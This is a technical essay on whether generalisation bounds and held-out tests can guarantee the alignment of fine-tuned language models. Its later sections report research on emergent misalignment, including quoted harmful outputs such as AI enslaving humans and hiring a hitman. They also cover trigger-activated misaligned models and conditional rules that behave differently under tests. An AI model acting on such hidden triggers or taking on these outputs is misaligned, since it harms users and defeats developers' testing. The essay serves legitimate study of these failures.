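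All requirements start with equal weight. In each round, the developer trains a model in the ordinary way to minimise the weighted average loss, then tests it on at least one fresh example from each requirement. The developer then multiplies each requirement's weight by $e^{\eta(\hat r-\tau)}$, where $\hat r$ is the measured loss and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. A requirement that the models keep violating gains weight until no model can achieve a low weighted loss without meeting it. The final system is an ensemble that picks one of the trained models at random for each task.

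The guarantee rests on two assumptions. There must be a single model that meets practically every requirement with some slack $\gamma$, and ordinary training must find, for every set of weights, a model whose expected weighted loss is within $\xi<\gamma$ of the best possible. Writing $\rho=\gamma-\xi$, the ensemble then meets every training requirement with slack $\rho/4$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after

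$$B\ge\frac{32\ln\big((n+1)/\delta\big)}{\rho^2}$$

rounds, where $n$ is the number of training requirements. For 1,000 requirements, $\rho=0.1$ and 95% confidence, this is about 31,700 trained models. The guarantee covers only the ensemble's average loss. A few of its models could hit every obstacle as long as the others hit few enough to keep the average below the threshold.

The first assumption fails if requirements conflict. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) describes a medical assistant with a safety rule that caps the probability of urgent need it may state. If a patient's true probability is 90% and the cap is 60%, the best permitted answer is still 0.23 nats from the truth in KL divergence. Strict requirements of accuracy and caution can then rule out every model, and weighting the requirements differently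 doesn't help. In the paper's bounds, estimation error shrinks with more tasks and examples, but the loss from the cap remains.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that the second assumption is stronger than low training loss, and they leave open how to meet it and what resources that would take. The assumption concerns expected loss on new examples, so it already assumes the ordinary generalisation that bounds for large updates usually fail to establish.

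### From training requirements to unseen ones

The boosting theorem covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's principal open question is how many training requirements a model must meet before one can expect it to meet others. They note that a union bound gives an answer if the number of possible models is finite and the expected loss on each requirement is known exactly. The calculation is then the same as for the simple bound, with requirements in place of examples. At a 10-point penalty, 1,000 requirements would support an update of only about 24 bits, so the bound is again vacuous for an ordinary LoRA. A requirement also takes more work to write than a prompt.

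An older theory, from Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011), also samples at two levels. It draws learning tasks, such as recognising a particular face, from an "environment", and then draws examples of each task. The learner looks for a family of models, such as networks that share the same features, that contains a good model for each new task. It then uses examples of the new task to choose one. In Aligned-PAC learning, however, a single model has to meet all the requirements, including new ones for which it gets no further training.

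Baxter's theorem gives a sufficient number of tasks for his own problem. The number depends on a "capacity", which measures how many families the learner could have chosen. Even at the smallest possible capacity, the theorem requires about 130,000 tasks to guarantee an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence. Baxter also points out that a good average does not rule out very bad results on some tasks. If the average loss is 0.1, as many as one task in five could have a loss of 0.5.

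Any answer for alignment will have to restrict how training can change a model. In *Training for Alignment*, the economists Gao and Wolitzky (2026) show why with a mathematical model of an agent that is trained in certain situations and adjusts its preferences in response. The agent then follows its training in those situations and its new preferences everywhere else. If the agent can change its preferences in any way, it can change them for the trained situations alone, and training has no effect elsewhere. If the possible changes are limited, training can carry over, and the best training overcorrects in the trained situations to shift the agent's behaviour in the others.

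It is disputed whether the limits on neural networks favour good behaviour. The online essay *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that a preference for simple solutions helps competence carry over to new situations but does much less for good conduct, and that overfitting is not the main obstacle. If that is right, adding training requirements may help less than hoped. The estimators for a finished model are still valid, because they measure the gap without assuming it is small.

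### Where the requirements come from

Every guarantee in the framework is relative to $\mathcal T$, which somebody has to construct. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that an intention is much easier to express through many specific requirements than through one loss. They concede that a large collection of requirements is useful only if it covers what matters, and that many near-duplicates may leave out important aspects.

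A developer usually has a list of requirements that a team wrote together, not independent draws from a distribution. Setting aside a random part of the list for validation shows how well the model does on the rest of the list, but not how it would do on requirements that another team would have written. If the team produced 3,506 requirements by varying 50 templates, the number of independent draws may be closer to 50.

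Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using an AI system to generate requirements from a description of the intended behaviour. A fixed generator with independent randomness would satisfy the sampling assumption exactly. The online discussion *Broadening the training set for alignment* includes the objection that if a process can reliably produce new situations together with good actions, one could use it directly to choose actions, and if its output is sloppy, training on it is less attractive. This objection is weaker for a generator of requirements, because it has to specify how to judge an action, which can be easier than finding a good one.

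A more serious worry, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua raise themselves, is that the generator and the model may share blind spots. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a small example of how a shared feature can hide a failure. The right answer is a bit $x_1$, and another bit $x_2$ is 0 in every training example. A model that answers $x_1$ when $x_2=0$ and the opposite when $x_2=1$ makes no errors in training, but is always wrong when $x_2=1$. If all the requirements from one generator share such a feature, fresh draws from the same generator will not reveal the failure.

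The average violation can also be low even when a model fails a rare but grave requirement. If a requirement has a weight of 1 in 10,000 under $\mathcal T$, there is about a 70% chance that none of the 3,506 draws includes it. Even a complete failure on it adds at most 0.0001 to the average squared violation, far below the permitted error of 0.1. Under the framework, the developer can give such a requirement more weight, as with the hazards in the driving example, or test it separately every time.

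Neither option helps with a requirement nobody thought of, because its weight is zero and it will never be drawn. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose that the generator look for missing requirements by examining the failures of candidate models. But a generator that adapts to the model no longer draws from a fixed distribution, so their sampling guarantees do not cover requirements found this way.

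## Whether a bound says more than a held-out test

A developer can also test a fine-tuned model on prompts that weren't used in training. The model is fixed before anyone sees its answers to them, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 10,000 held-out questions marked right or wrong, the true accuracy is at most 1.2 percentage points below the measured accuracy, at 95% confidence. This margin is the same whether fine-tuning trained thirteen parameters or eight billion. By comparison, Zhu and colleagues used more than 400,000 training prompts in every domain to get bounds within 6 to 11 percentage points of the student's accuracy.

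A held-out test is normally the better choice for a developer who only wants to know a model's accuracy. A bound computed from the training data (a "training-set bound") could still be useful if examples are scarce, if the same test set has to be used to choose between many models, or if the aim is to explain why a model generalises.

### What a held-out test guarantees

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argues that researchers should report an exact version of the test-set bound. If a model with true error rate $p$ answers $m$ independent questions, its number of errors follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. After $k$ errors, the bound is the largest $p$ that would still produce $k$ or fewer errors with probability at least $\delta$:

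$$\max\Big\{p:\;\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}p^j(1-p)^{m-j}\ge\delta\Big\}.$$

This bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's inequality when errors are rare. For 100 errors in 10,000 answers, it limits the true error rate to about 1.2%, compared with 2.2% from Hoeffding. With no errors, the limit is about $\ln(1/\delta)/m$, or 0.03% for 10,000 answers. Many people instead report the average plus or minus two standard deviations. Langford points out that this interval has zero width after a perfect score, however few questions the test contained.

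Zhu and colleagues prove a test-set bound themselves, as an extension of their theorem to prompts from other domains. Take $m'$ labelled prompts with $n'$ answers each, and a model chosen without using them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected reward is no lower than the measured reward minus

$$\Delta\left(1+\frac1{\sqrt{n'}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m'}} .$$

This bound no longer includes the description length because it covers only one model. Zhu and colleagues used it to test each of their four students on the other three domains. They call all twelve results non-vacuous, although only nine exceed the base model's accuracy. In the best result, for the mathematics student on general knowledge, the bound was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy.

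The proof does not require the prompts to come from a new domain. With 4,096 fresh problems from the training distribution and 64 answers to each, the penalty would be 2.4 points. By the formula, the penalties in the four training-set bounds were between 6.0 and 10.9 points. A test could match them with only about 200 to 650 held-out prompts.

In the mathematics experiment, a held-out test would have taken almost no extra work. Training used less than 6% of the dataset, so about 3,870 of the 4,096 problems in the evaluation sample were probably new to the student. Discarding the rest would give a test-set bound with a penalty of 2.5 points, provided that nobody had used the sample to choose the model. The same test would work for the teacher, whose update is far too long for an informative training-set bound. According to the paper's breakdown, compressing the teacher into the student lowered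 accuracy by 6 to 11 points in three of the domains, so a developer who insists on a training-set bound gets a less accurate model as well as a looser guarantee.

### When examples are scarce

Those experiments had far more prompts than they needed for training. With a small dataset, though, holding out examples for a test leaves the model fewer to learn from. Langford notes that for some combinations of task and algorithm, adding the held-out examples to the training set would cut the true error from 50% to zero.

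We can work out how short an update must be for a training-set bound to win. Suppose it uses all $m$ examples, while a test uses a share $f$ of them, and the measured error is the same in both cases. Comparing the two penalties shows that the training-set bound is tighter only if

$$\ln\frac1{P(h)}<\left(\frac1f-1\right)\ln\frac1\delta .$$

The number of examples cancels out, so collecting more data doesn't improve the training-set bound relative to the held-out one. At 95% confidence and with a tenth of the data held out, the training-set bound is tighter only if the update can be described in less than 27 nats, or 39 bits. Even the update of 13 numbers takes 208 bits. However, this comparison leaves out any accuracy the model loses by training on less data.

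Langford compared training-set bounds with test-set bounds on small datasets. For decision trees, a training-set bound that used all the data was sometimes tighter than a test-set bound that used 20% of it, mainly on the smaller datasets. For support vector machines, tested on eight datasets with 145 to 1,428 examples, the test-set bound was better, even though it used only 30% of the data and the PAC-Bayes training-set bound could use all of it.

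In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) used datasets of 30 to 60 examples, where training-set bounds should have their best chance of beating a held-out test. They generated 80,000 artificial tasks of sorting points on a line into two classes, and trained networks on these tasks to choose the classifier, the prior and even the form of the PAC-Bayes bound, so that the bound would be as tight as possible on average. They also trained a competing method to do well on held-out examples.

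On new tasks of the same kind, the exact test-set bound was the tightest, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing. The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than the Chernoff test-set bound, a common approximation to the exact one. Foong and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the PAC-Bayes and exact bounds to the standard PAC-Bayes proof. If training leaves the prior unchanged, the proof can at best reproduce the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the exact one. For example, with one error on 18 held-out examples, the upper limit on the error rate at 90% confidence is 24% under the Chernoff bound and 20% under the exact bound.

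The method that held data back gave the tightest guarantee but a worse classifier. At the same 40% split, its true error was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes method, which could learn from every example. A developer who compared only the guarantees would have deployed the worse model.

*Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) differs from Foong and colleagues on which guarantee is tighter. In experiments on four datasets with varying amounts of data removed, networks trained on all the remaining data could get tighter PAC-Bayes bounds than the test-set bounds of ordinary networks. The two strategies train different kinds of network, so part of the difference may come from the training method.

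A developer can also combine the two approaches by training on some of the data, centring the prior on the result and then adjusting the model with all the data. The penalty then depends only on the adjustment, and the bound is computed on the examples that were not used to set the prior. If there is no adjustment, the bound is essentially a test-set bound. This could be useful for fine-tuning on a few dozen expert judgements, but a developer with 10,000 examples can usually set aside 1,000 for a test.

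### Choosing between many models

A test-set bound is valid only if nobody used the test to choose the model. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models on the same 1,000 questions, and every model has a true accuracy of 80%, with unrelated errors. Their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, and the best of 1,000 scores is typically 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The highest-scoring model therefore scores about 84%, roughly four points above its true accuracy.

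The simple bound with equal weights corrects for this choice. Here it raises the penalty from 3.9 points for a single model to 7.0. A corrected test and a training-set bound therefore use the same theorem, but the test covers a list of finished models, while the training-set bound covers every update the code can describe.

The correction requires a list fixed in advance, but developers often use one round of test results to design the next model. In an extreme case of this reuse, a developer has 1,000 programs that answer 10,000 yes-or-no test questions at random. The developer reverses all the answers of any program that scores below 50%, then has the programs vote on each question. After the reversals, each program is right on about 50.4% of these questions by luck, and the majority vote is right on about 60%. On new questions, the vote is right half the time.

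The correction for 1,000 candidates allows for an error of only 2.2 points, and it does not apply here because the vote was not one of the original candidates. A valid list must include every vote that the test results could have produced. Each program's score decided only whether to reverse its answers, so there are $2^{1000}$ possible votes. The correction for a list of this length is 18.7 points, which covers the 10-point error.

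A training-set bound avoids this problem because it holds for all describable models at once, so a developer can compute it after every round and keep the best model without further correction. The version that Zhu and colleagues used has only part of this advantage, because its term for measuring the reward on 4,096 prompts requires a model chosen independently of that sample. A developer would have to draw a new sample from the training set in each round or correct for the reuse.

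A developer with enough data can also solve the problem with fresh tests. The mathematics problems left out of training would fill more than 100 separate tests of 4,096 problems each. If each of 100 successive models had its own test, all 100 guarantees would hold together at 95% confidence with a penalty of 3.6 points. A training-set bound is most useful when a developer has many rounds of selection and too few examples for a new test each time.

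### What the test prompts must be like

The test prompts also have to be new to the base model. If the model saw them during pretraining, the test fails for the same reason as a training-set bound. The test is much easier to repair, though, because a few hundred questions written after the base model was finished may be enough, while the training-set bound would need hundreds of thousands.

Test prompts can also resemble the training prompts too closely. A random split of the text-to-SQL dataset, for example, puts questions about the same database in both the training and test sets. If users will bring their own databases, the developer should hold out whole databases and count each one as a single example.

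Finally, the prompts have to come from the distribution the developer cares about. Unlike a training-set bound, a test can use prompts from any source, including a sample of real users' requests, as long as the developer can get correct labels for them.

### Explaining why a model generalises

Unlike a test score, a compression bound gives a reason for a model's success, which is that such a simple update would rarely fit this many examples by chance. Langford says that if a model has a short description and does well on its training data, a reasonable person should be convinced that it has learned something. He adds that other kinds of evidence may also be convincing, and that the looseness of the bounds suggests they exist.

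An explanation should also predict something that nobody has measured yet. The compression account predicted that networks trained on more random labels would be harder to compress, and Zhou and colleagues found that they were. That result supports the account even though their bounds were far from tight. Such an explanation is useful to a developer who wants a certificate only if it improves a decision.

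In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) claim to offer both a certificate and an explanation. They divide the space of possible examples into regions, and their bound includes a computable penalty that depends on how the training examples are spread among them. For one image model with a validation error of 20%, they report a bound of 30% without compressing the model or holding out a large test set.

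However, the formula uses no information about the network except its training error, so it can't be valid for every trained network. Zhang and colleagues trained a network that fitted 95% of random labels on ImageNet. With 1.2 million images spread evenly over 200 regions, the formula's penalty can be as low as 24 points at 90% confidence, which would limit that network's error on new images to about 29%. But because the labels are random across 1,000 categories, the error must be about 99.9%. The proof appears to fix the trained model and then treat its training examples as a fresh sample. If the sample were fresh, Hoeffding's inequality would give a penalty of only about 0.1 points.

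### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The best evidence for training-set bounds would be a case where using the bound led to the right decision and using a held-out test, with the same data, led to the wrong one. Langford warns that choosing the model with the lowest bound improves the worst case but need not lower the true error. Madras and colleagues report an encouraging result for hate-speech prompts, where the prompt found by minimising the bound had a lower test error than the one found by minimising training error. But that comparison does not show whether holding back some of the 160 examples would have worked as well. Zhu and colleagues do not report such a case either.

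To compare a bound with a held-out test directly, researchers could give two teams the same labelled examples and computing time, and have each team choose between fine-tuned models over many rounds. One team would use a training-set bound, and the other a held-out test corrected for reuse. The researchers would then compare the teams' choices on a large sample that neither team had seen. The bound is most likely to be the better guide when there are a few dozen examples or hundreds of rounds. If the team using it still chose worse models under those conditions, a developer would have little practical reason to compute one.

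## Whether a guarantee on training prompts covers deployment

Held-out tests and training-set bounds both limit the average error over prompts from one distribution. Many of the failures that worry alignment researchers hardly affect this average, because they are very rare or occur only in situations the developer never sampled. Researchers who prove bounds, such as Zhu and colleagues, don't deny this, but there is disagreement about how much a guaranteed average is worth for alignment if it leaves these failures out.

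### Rare failures

Suppose a developer tests a finished model on 10,000 independent prompts and finds no harmful answers. At 95% confidence, this rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model a billion times, there could still be about 300,000 harmful answers. Showing with the same confidence that the expected number is at most one would take about three billion tests without a failure.

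A training-set bound is much worse at ruling out rare failures. In the mathematics experiment of Zhu and colleagues, the error over prompts alone adds about 8 percentage points to the bound. Even if a model never failed in training, a bound this loose would be consistent with failures on about 8% of new prompts, or about 80 million failures in a billion uses.

Part of the problem is Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for as much random variation as there would be if the model failed half of the time. A model with no failures in training has a better bound. If its true failure rate is more than $\varepsilon$, the chance that it passes $m$ independent examples is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to the hypothesis's share of the permitted failure probability, $P(h)\,\delta$, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

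$$R(h)\le\frac{\ln\frac1{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{m}$$

for every hypothesis with zero training error. The penalty now shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$.

With the 7,726-bit update and 456,285 prompts from the mathematics experiment, this formula gives a limit of 1.2%. This figure is calculated here, not taken from a published result, and the student did not solve every problem. A developer could apply the formula to a different measure, such as whether an answer contains dangerous instructions, but would have to check an answer to every training prompt, not just a sample of 4,096. If one answer in 1,000 failed, the bound would be about 1.5%.

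A limit of 1.2% still allows 12 million failures in a billion uses. A held-out test with the same number of prompts and no failures would give a limit of about 6,600 failures in a billion uses. The training-set bound is about 1,800 times looser because it has to cover every update that the code can describe.

Even a very large random sample can miss a rare kind of prompt. If a dangerous kind of request makes up one prompt in a million, a random sample of 456,285 prompts has a 63% chance of containing none. In a billion uses, such requests would come up about 1,000 times. A model that failed on all of them but no others would have an average failure rate of one in a million, which is compatible with all of these limits. Such requests need their own tests, just as rare but serious requirements do.

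### When the prompts change

Some changes in the prompts do little damage to a guarantee. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a prompt $x$ in training and $q(x)$ its probability in deployment. If deployment makes no prompt more than $W$ times as likely as it was in training, then

$$R_q(h)=\sum_x q(x)\,R(h,x)\le W\sum_x p(x)\,R(h,x)=W\,R_p(h),$$

where $R_p$ and $R_q$ are the expected losses under the two distributions. The failure rate can therefore grow at most $W$-fold. With a limit of 3 in 10,000 and $W=10$, it stays below 3 in 1,000. But if the guarantee is only that at most 20% of the answers are wrong, it becomes empty at $W=5$. The reward-shift bound for RLHF uses the same reweighting, with an average of the squared ratio in place of its maximum.

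The ratio can be very large for text even when the change seems small. If each word of a 100-word prompt is only 10% more likely in deployment than in training, given the words before it, the whole prompt is about 14,000 times as likely.

If deployment includes a prompt that could not have occurred in training, $W$ is infinite. The guarantee can still be useful if such prompts are rare. If they make up a share $\nu$ of deployment, and the ratio of deployment probability to training probability is at most $W$ for all other prompts, the failure rate in deployment is at most $\nu+W R_p(h)$. A share of 1% may be acceptable for ordinary mistakes, but it is a serious gap for grave failures because it allows 10 million of them in a billion uses.

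Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a well-known bound in 2010 that doesn't require this ratio to be finite. For yes-or-no classifiers from a class $\mathcal H$, it can be written as

$$R_q(h)\le R_p(h)+\sup_{g,g'\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_q[g\ne g']-\Pr_p[g\ne g']\Big|+\lambda,\qquad\lambda=\min_{g\in\mathcal H}\big[R_p(g)+R_q(g)\big].$$

The middle term measures the largest change, from training to deployment, in how often two classifiers disagree. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier achieves on the two distributions.

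The proof compares $h$ with this best classifier, $g^*$. In deployment, $h$ can be wrong only where $g^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. The middle term limits how much more often they disagree in deployment than in training. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these errors to the middle term gives the bound.

A developer of a language model can't usefully measure either of the extra terms. Estimating the middle term requires a sample of deployment prompts, though not their correct answers, and the term covers every pair of models that training could have returned. If all training prompts are in English and all deployment prompts are in French, a flexible class of models probably contains two that always agree on the English prompts and always disagree on the French ones. The term is then 1 and the bound is vacuous. Estimating the term from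 a sample also requires uniform convergence over pairs of models, which brings back the large penalties for adapters.

Measuring $\lambda$ requires correct answers to deployment prompts. A developer who had these could test the model on them directly. Without them, the developer has to assume that $\lambda$ is small, meaning that some model in the class does well in both settings, and the theorem gives no way to check this.

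The cross-domain tests by Zhu and colleagues show how much a change of domain can matter. Their text-to-SQL student had a guarantee of about 56% on new database questions, but its test-set bound on mathematics was 4 points below the base model's accuracy. The 2.4-point penalty accounts for more than half of that gap. None of the students from the other three domains had a guarantee above 13% on text-to-SQL. The researchers could measure these results because a program can check the answers in each domain, whereas judging whether a model behaved well in an unfamiliar situation often takes a person.

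### Models that agree in training

A bound on ordinary prompts can miss a failure that depends on a feature that never varies in training, as can a test on requirements. Suppose one update makes a model solve problems honestly on every prompt, and a second does the same except that the model does something harmful when the feature takes a value it never had in training. The two models earn the same reward in training and get the same score on any held-out test from that distribution.

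The bound could still differ between the two updates because it depends on the length of their descriptions, but the difference would be too small to show which one training had produced. If the conditional rule takes 100 extra bits, the mathematics update grows from 7,726 to 7,826 bits. With 456,285 prompts, the error over prompts then rises from 7.68 to 7.73 points.

This arithmetic doesn't show that the conditional rule is likely. An extra 100 bits reduces an update's weight in the prior by a factor of about $10^{30}$, but this has little effect on the bound, because the penalty grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the inverse weight. If the prior gave the actual probability that training returns each update, we could dismiss any particular rule of this kind, but not all of them together, because there are up to $2^{100}$ ways to choose the extra bits.

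The theorem doesn't require the prior to match how likely training is to produce each rule. It uses the prior's weights only to divide up the permitted failure probability, and gradient descent doesn't draw its updates from the prior. The number of bits needed to specify a conditional rule also depends on what the base model already represents. A rule that applies when a prompt looks like a test might need far fewer than 100 bits if the base model already recognises tests. Estimating how often training produces such rules therefore takes experiments on trained models.

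### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence on how fine-tuning affects unrelated prompts comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was insecure code without comment or explanation. On validation tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, so it had generalised well by the standard of its training data.

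The fine-tuned model's answers also changed on prompts unrelated to code. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it answered that AI should enslave humans, and it told a user who had had enough of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. On selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this "emergent misalignment".

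In *Emergent Misalignment*, the first report of the effect, Betley, Tan and colleagues also trained several comparison models. One group learned from secure code, and another from the same insecure code but with prompts in which the user asked for it, for example for teaching. Neither group showed similar misalignment. The results were averaged over ten runs on insecure code and six for each comparison group, so one unlucky training run does not explain the effect. The two groups trained on insecure code learned the same answers, so a bound on the coding loss could have had almost the same value for both, even though they behaved differently on other prompts.

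The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the 20% comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. Asking for answers in a Python or JSON format raised the rate. With a Python template, misaligned answers appeared even in models that had given none on the original questions, so testing with ordinary questions would not have revealed the problem.

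Betley and colleagues also produced models that were misaligned only if a trigger, such as a specific word, appeared in the prompt. So fine-tuning can teach a model a conditional rule when the training data contain the condition, but this result doesn't show how often such rules arise when the data contain no trigger.

Stopping training early doesn't seem to be a simple remedy. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, every ten steps as it learned to write secure or insecure code. The two versions began to differ on coding first, and then on the alignment questions at around step 40. But coding performance kept improving after that, so stopping at step 40 would have produced a model that was worse at its task.

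### How common the effect is

Later experiments found large differences between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used LoRA to fine-tune eight open models on each of 13 datasets chosen to produce emergent misalignment. They tested the results on 3,202 items about eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content, and left out items on the same subject as the training data. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, their score is

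$$\frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, scores 0.5.

The average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero, so the bad answers caused the increase, not fine-tuning itself. The two newest models scored lowest, which is encouraging, but Domingues and colleagues point out that LoRA changed the attention layers in only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, which may have limited the effect of fine-tuning. Ministral-3-14B also lost about 7 points on tests of ability, so part of its high score may reflect lower competence. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, and language models judged the answers.

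Their results also show how much a small test can miss. When fine-tuned on the insecure-code dataset, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight original questions but a discrimination score of 0.18. Domingues and colleagues also compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions. In 68% of these pairs, the scores for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

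Training data that looks harmless can also have such side effects. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which one pass through Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, raised a chat model's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. The fine-tuning undid some of the model's earlier safety training, which is not necessarily emergent misalignment, but a bound on the Alpaca loss would not reveal it either.

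An update with a short description can still have broad effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct already contained a small set of internal directions associated with broad misalignment. Removing these directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. If the base model already has such directions, a few bits may be enough to switch on a broad change in behaviour, so the compression that makes a bound informative would not protect against such a change.

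These internal directions might also help developers predict problems. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. If this works for other models and datasets, developers could use it to choose which questions to test first.

### Why a small update can spread

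Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that some change on other prompts is unavoidable under certain conditions. They define spillover as half of the average squared change in a model's outputs on a chosen set of evaluation inputs. Suppose gradient descent fits a few examples with squared error while the weights stay close to their starting values. Leaving out a scaling factor, the theorem then has the form

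$$\text{spillover}\ge c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2 .$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\|r_0\|$ is the distance between the original outputs on the fine-tuning examples and their targets, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that a unit step in the weights can change those outputs. The weights must therefore move at least roughly $\|r_0\|/\sigma_{\max}$ to fit the examples. The overlap $\gamma$ is the smallest typical change on the evaluation inputs from a unit step in any of the directions in which the examples can move the weights. Multiplying the distance the weights must move by $\gamma$ gives the smallest possible change on the evaluation inputs.

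When gradient descent on one example changes a linear model's output on that example, it also changes the output on every input that is not at right angles to the example. If the output on the example changes by 1, the output on any other input vector of the same length changes by the cosine of the angle between the two. If this cosine is typically 0.3, outputs on such inputs typically change by about 0.3.

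Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on small models, the largest of which had one attention layer followed by a small network. Spillover increased with the overlap. A penalty for moving away from the original weights kept the models closer to them, but large overlaps still led to large spillover. They also report that spillover can grow as evaluation inputs get further from the fine-tuning examples. In that experiment, however, the more distant inputs were also larger, and changing a linear model's weights changes its outputs more on larger inputs.

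The theorem gets weaker as the number of examples grows, because $\gamma$ describes the direction with the least effect. The theorem also concerns only how much the outputs change, not whether they get worse. The same overlap could spread good behaviour from safety training to other prompts. Awasthi and colleagues say their explanation of emergent misalignment still needs testing on real language models.

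Chen, Dong and colleagues give a limit in the other direction. If one adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, the expected score on any benchmark with values between 0 and 1 changes during fine-tuning by at most

$$\frac{\|\theta_{\mathrm{sft}}-\theta_0\|}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma},$$

where the numerator is the distance between the weights before and after. This covers any fixed set of prompts, including ones from deployment, but it is very loose. For Qwen2.5-7B, noise of $\sigma=0.003$ left the score on one safety benchmark nearly unchanged. At that value, changing each of seven billion weights by one hundred-millionth already allows the score to drop by about 11 points. A sharper version of the theorem roughly halves this if the original score is 90%, but such a change is still far smaller than ordinary fine-tuning makes.

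### Testing and retraining after release

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on unrelated prompts, so test results may not hold after the next update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that two models can give the same answer to every prompt and still behave differently after the same further training. Even unlimited testing of a model's answers therefore can't guarantee how it will behave after an update, so a developer has to test again after every change.

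Repeated testing and retraining can also help with new kinds of prompts. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed studying "low-stakes" situations, in which a few decisions cannot do much harm and only average behaviour over a long period matters. In these situations, a developer can keep collecting prompts from deployment, judge the model's answers and train on them. The model may behave badly for a while when the prompts change, but retraining corrects it before the damage adds up.

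This argument resembles a result from online learning, where a model learns from a sequence of examples that need not come from a fixed distribution. Let $\rho$ be the greatest harm that one decision can do, $k$ the number of decisions before retraining takes effect and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to the order of

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt T .$$

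The average loss per decision is then of the order of $\rho k/\sqrt T$, which shrinks over time. With $k=1{,}000$ and the hidden constant set to 1, it is a tenth of $\rho$ after 100 million decisions and a hundredth of $\rho$ after 10 billion. This may be acceptable if $\rho$ is the harm from one unhelpful answer, but the limit is useless if a single decision could cause a disaster, because after 100 million decisions it allows total harm equal to 10 million disasters.

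The proof for online learning requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Christiano expected a similar result to hold for neural networks but did not prove it. The argument also assumes that the developer can judge the new answers correctly. If people can't recognise a harmful answer, retraining won't correct it, and the harms can add up even when no single decision matters much.

Retraining also can't correct a failure that nobody has found. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 random conversations a week. If a new kind of failure affects 1% of conversations, the first week's sample will almost certainly include it. If it affects one in a million, finding it will take about 1,000 weeks on average. If users have 10 million conversations a week, the failure will have affected about 10,000 of them by then.

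## Which conclusions about fine-tuning stages survive

Papers about fine-tuning often draw general conclusions about its stages, for example that reinforcement learning generalises while SFT memorises. A loose bound can't support such a comparison, because upper limits of 430% and 600% are compatible with either method having the smaller gap. A conclusion about a stage needs at least one of these:

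- a non-vacuous bound whose value implies the conclusion
- an upper and a lower bound that match, under assumptions that hold for the models in question
- an experiment that would be just as convincing if nobody had proved a bound

Nobody has proved matching bounds for any of the five conclusions examined here. The nearest results, on the rank of LoRA adapters, assume models far simpler than a transformer.

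### RLVR with very small updates

The best-supported conclusion is that RLVR can improve a model at a task with a very small update, and that the improvement carries over to new prompts of the same kind. The bounds of Zhu and colleagues imply this directly for a model with four billion weights, because they exceed the base model's accuracy in all four domains. This result assumes that the base model had not already seen the prompts.

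But each bound covers only one trained student. All four students started from the same base model, and every run used the same random seed, so the evidence for the method in general is only four successes. The students also imitated a teacher that had learned from rewards, rather than learning from rewards themselves. The bound does not depend on how training found the update, so it would have been the same if SFT had produced that update. The bounds therefore show that the improvement generalises, but not that reinforcement learning is the reason.

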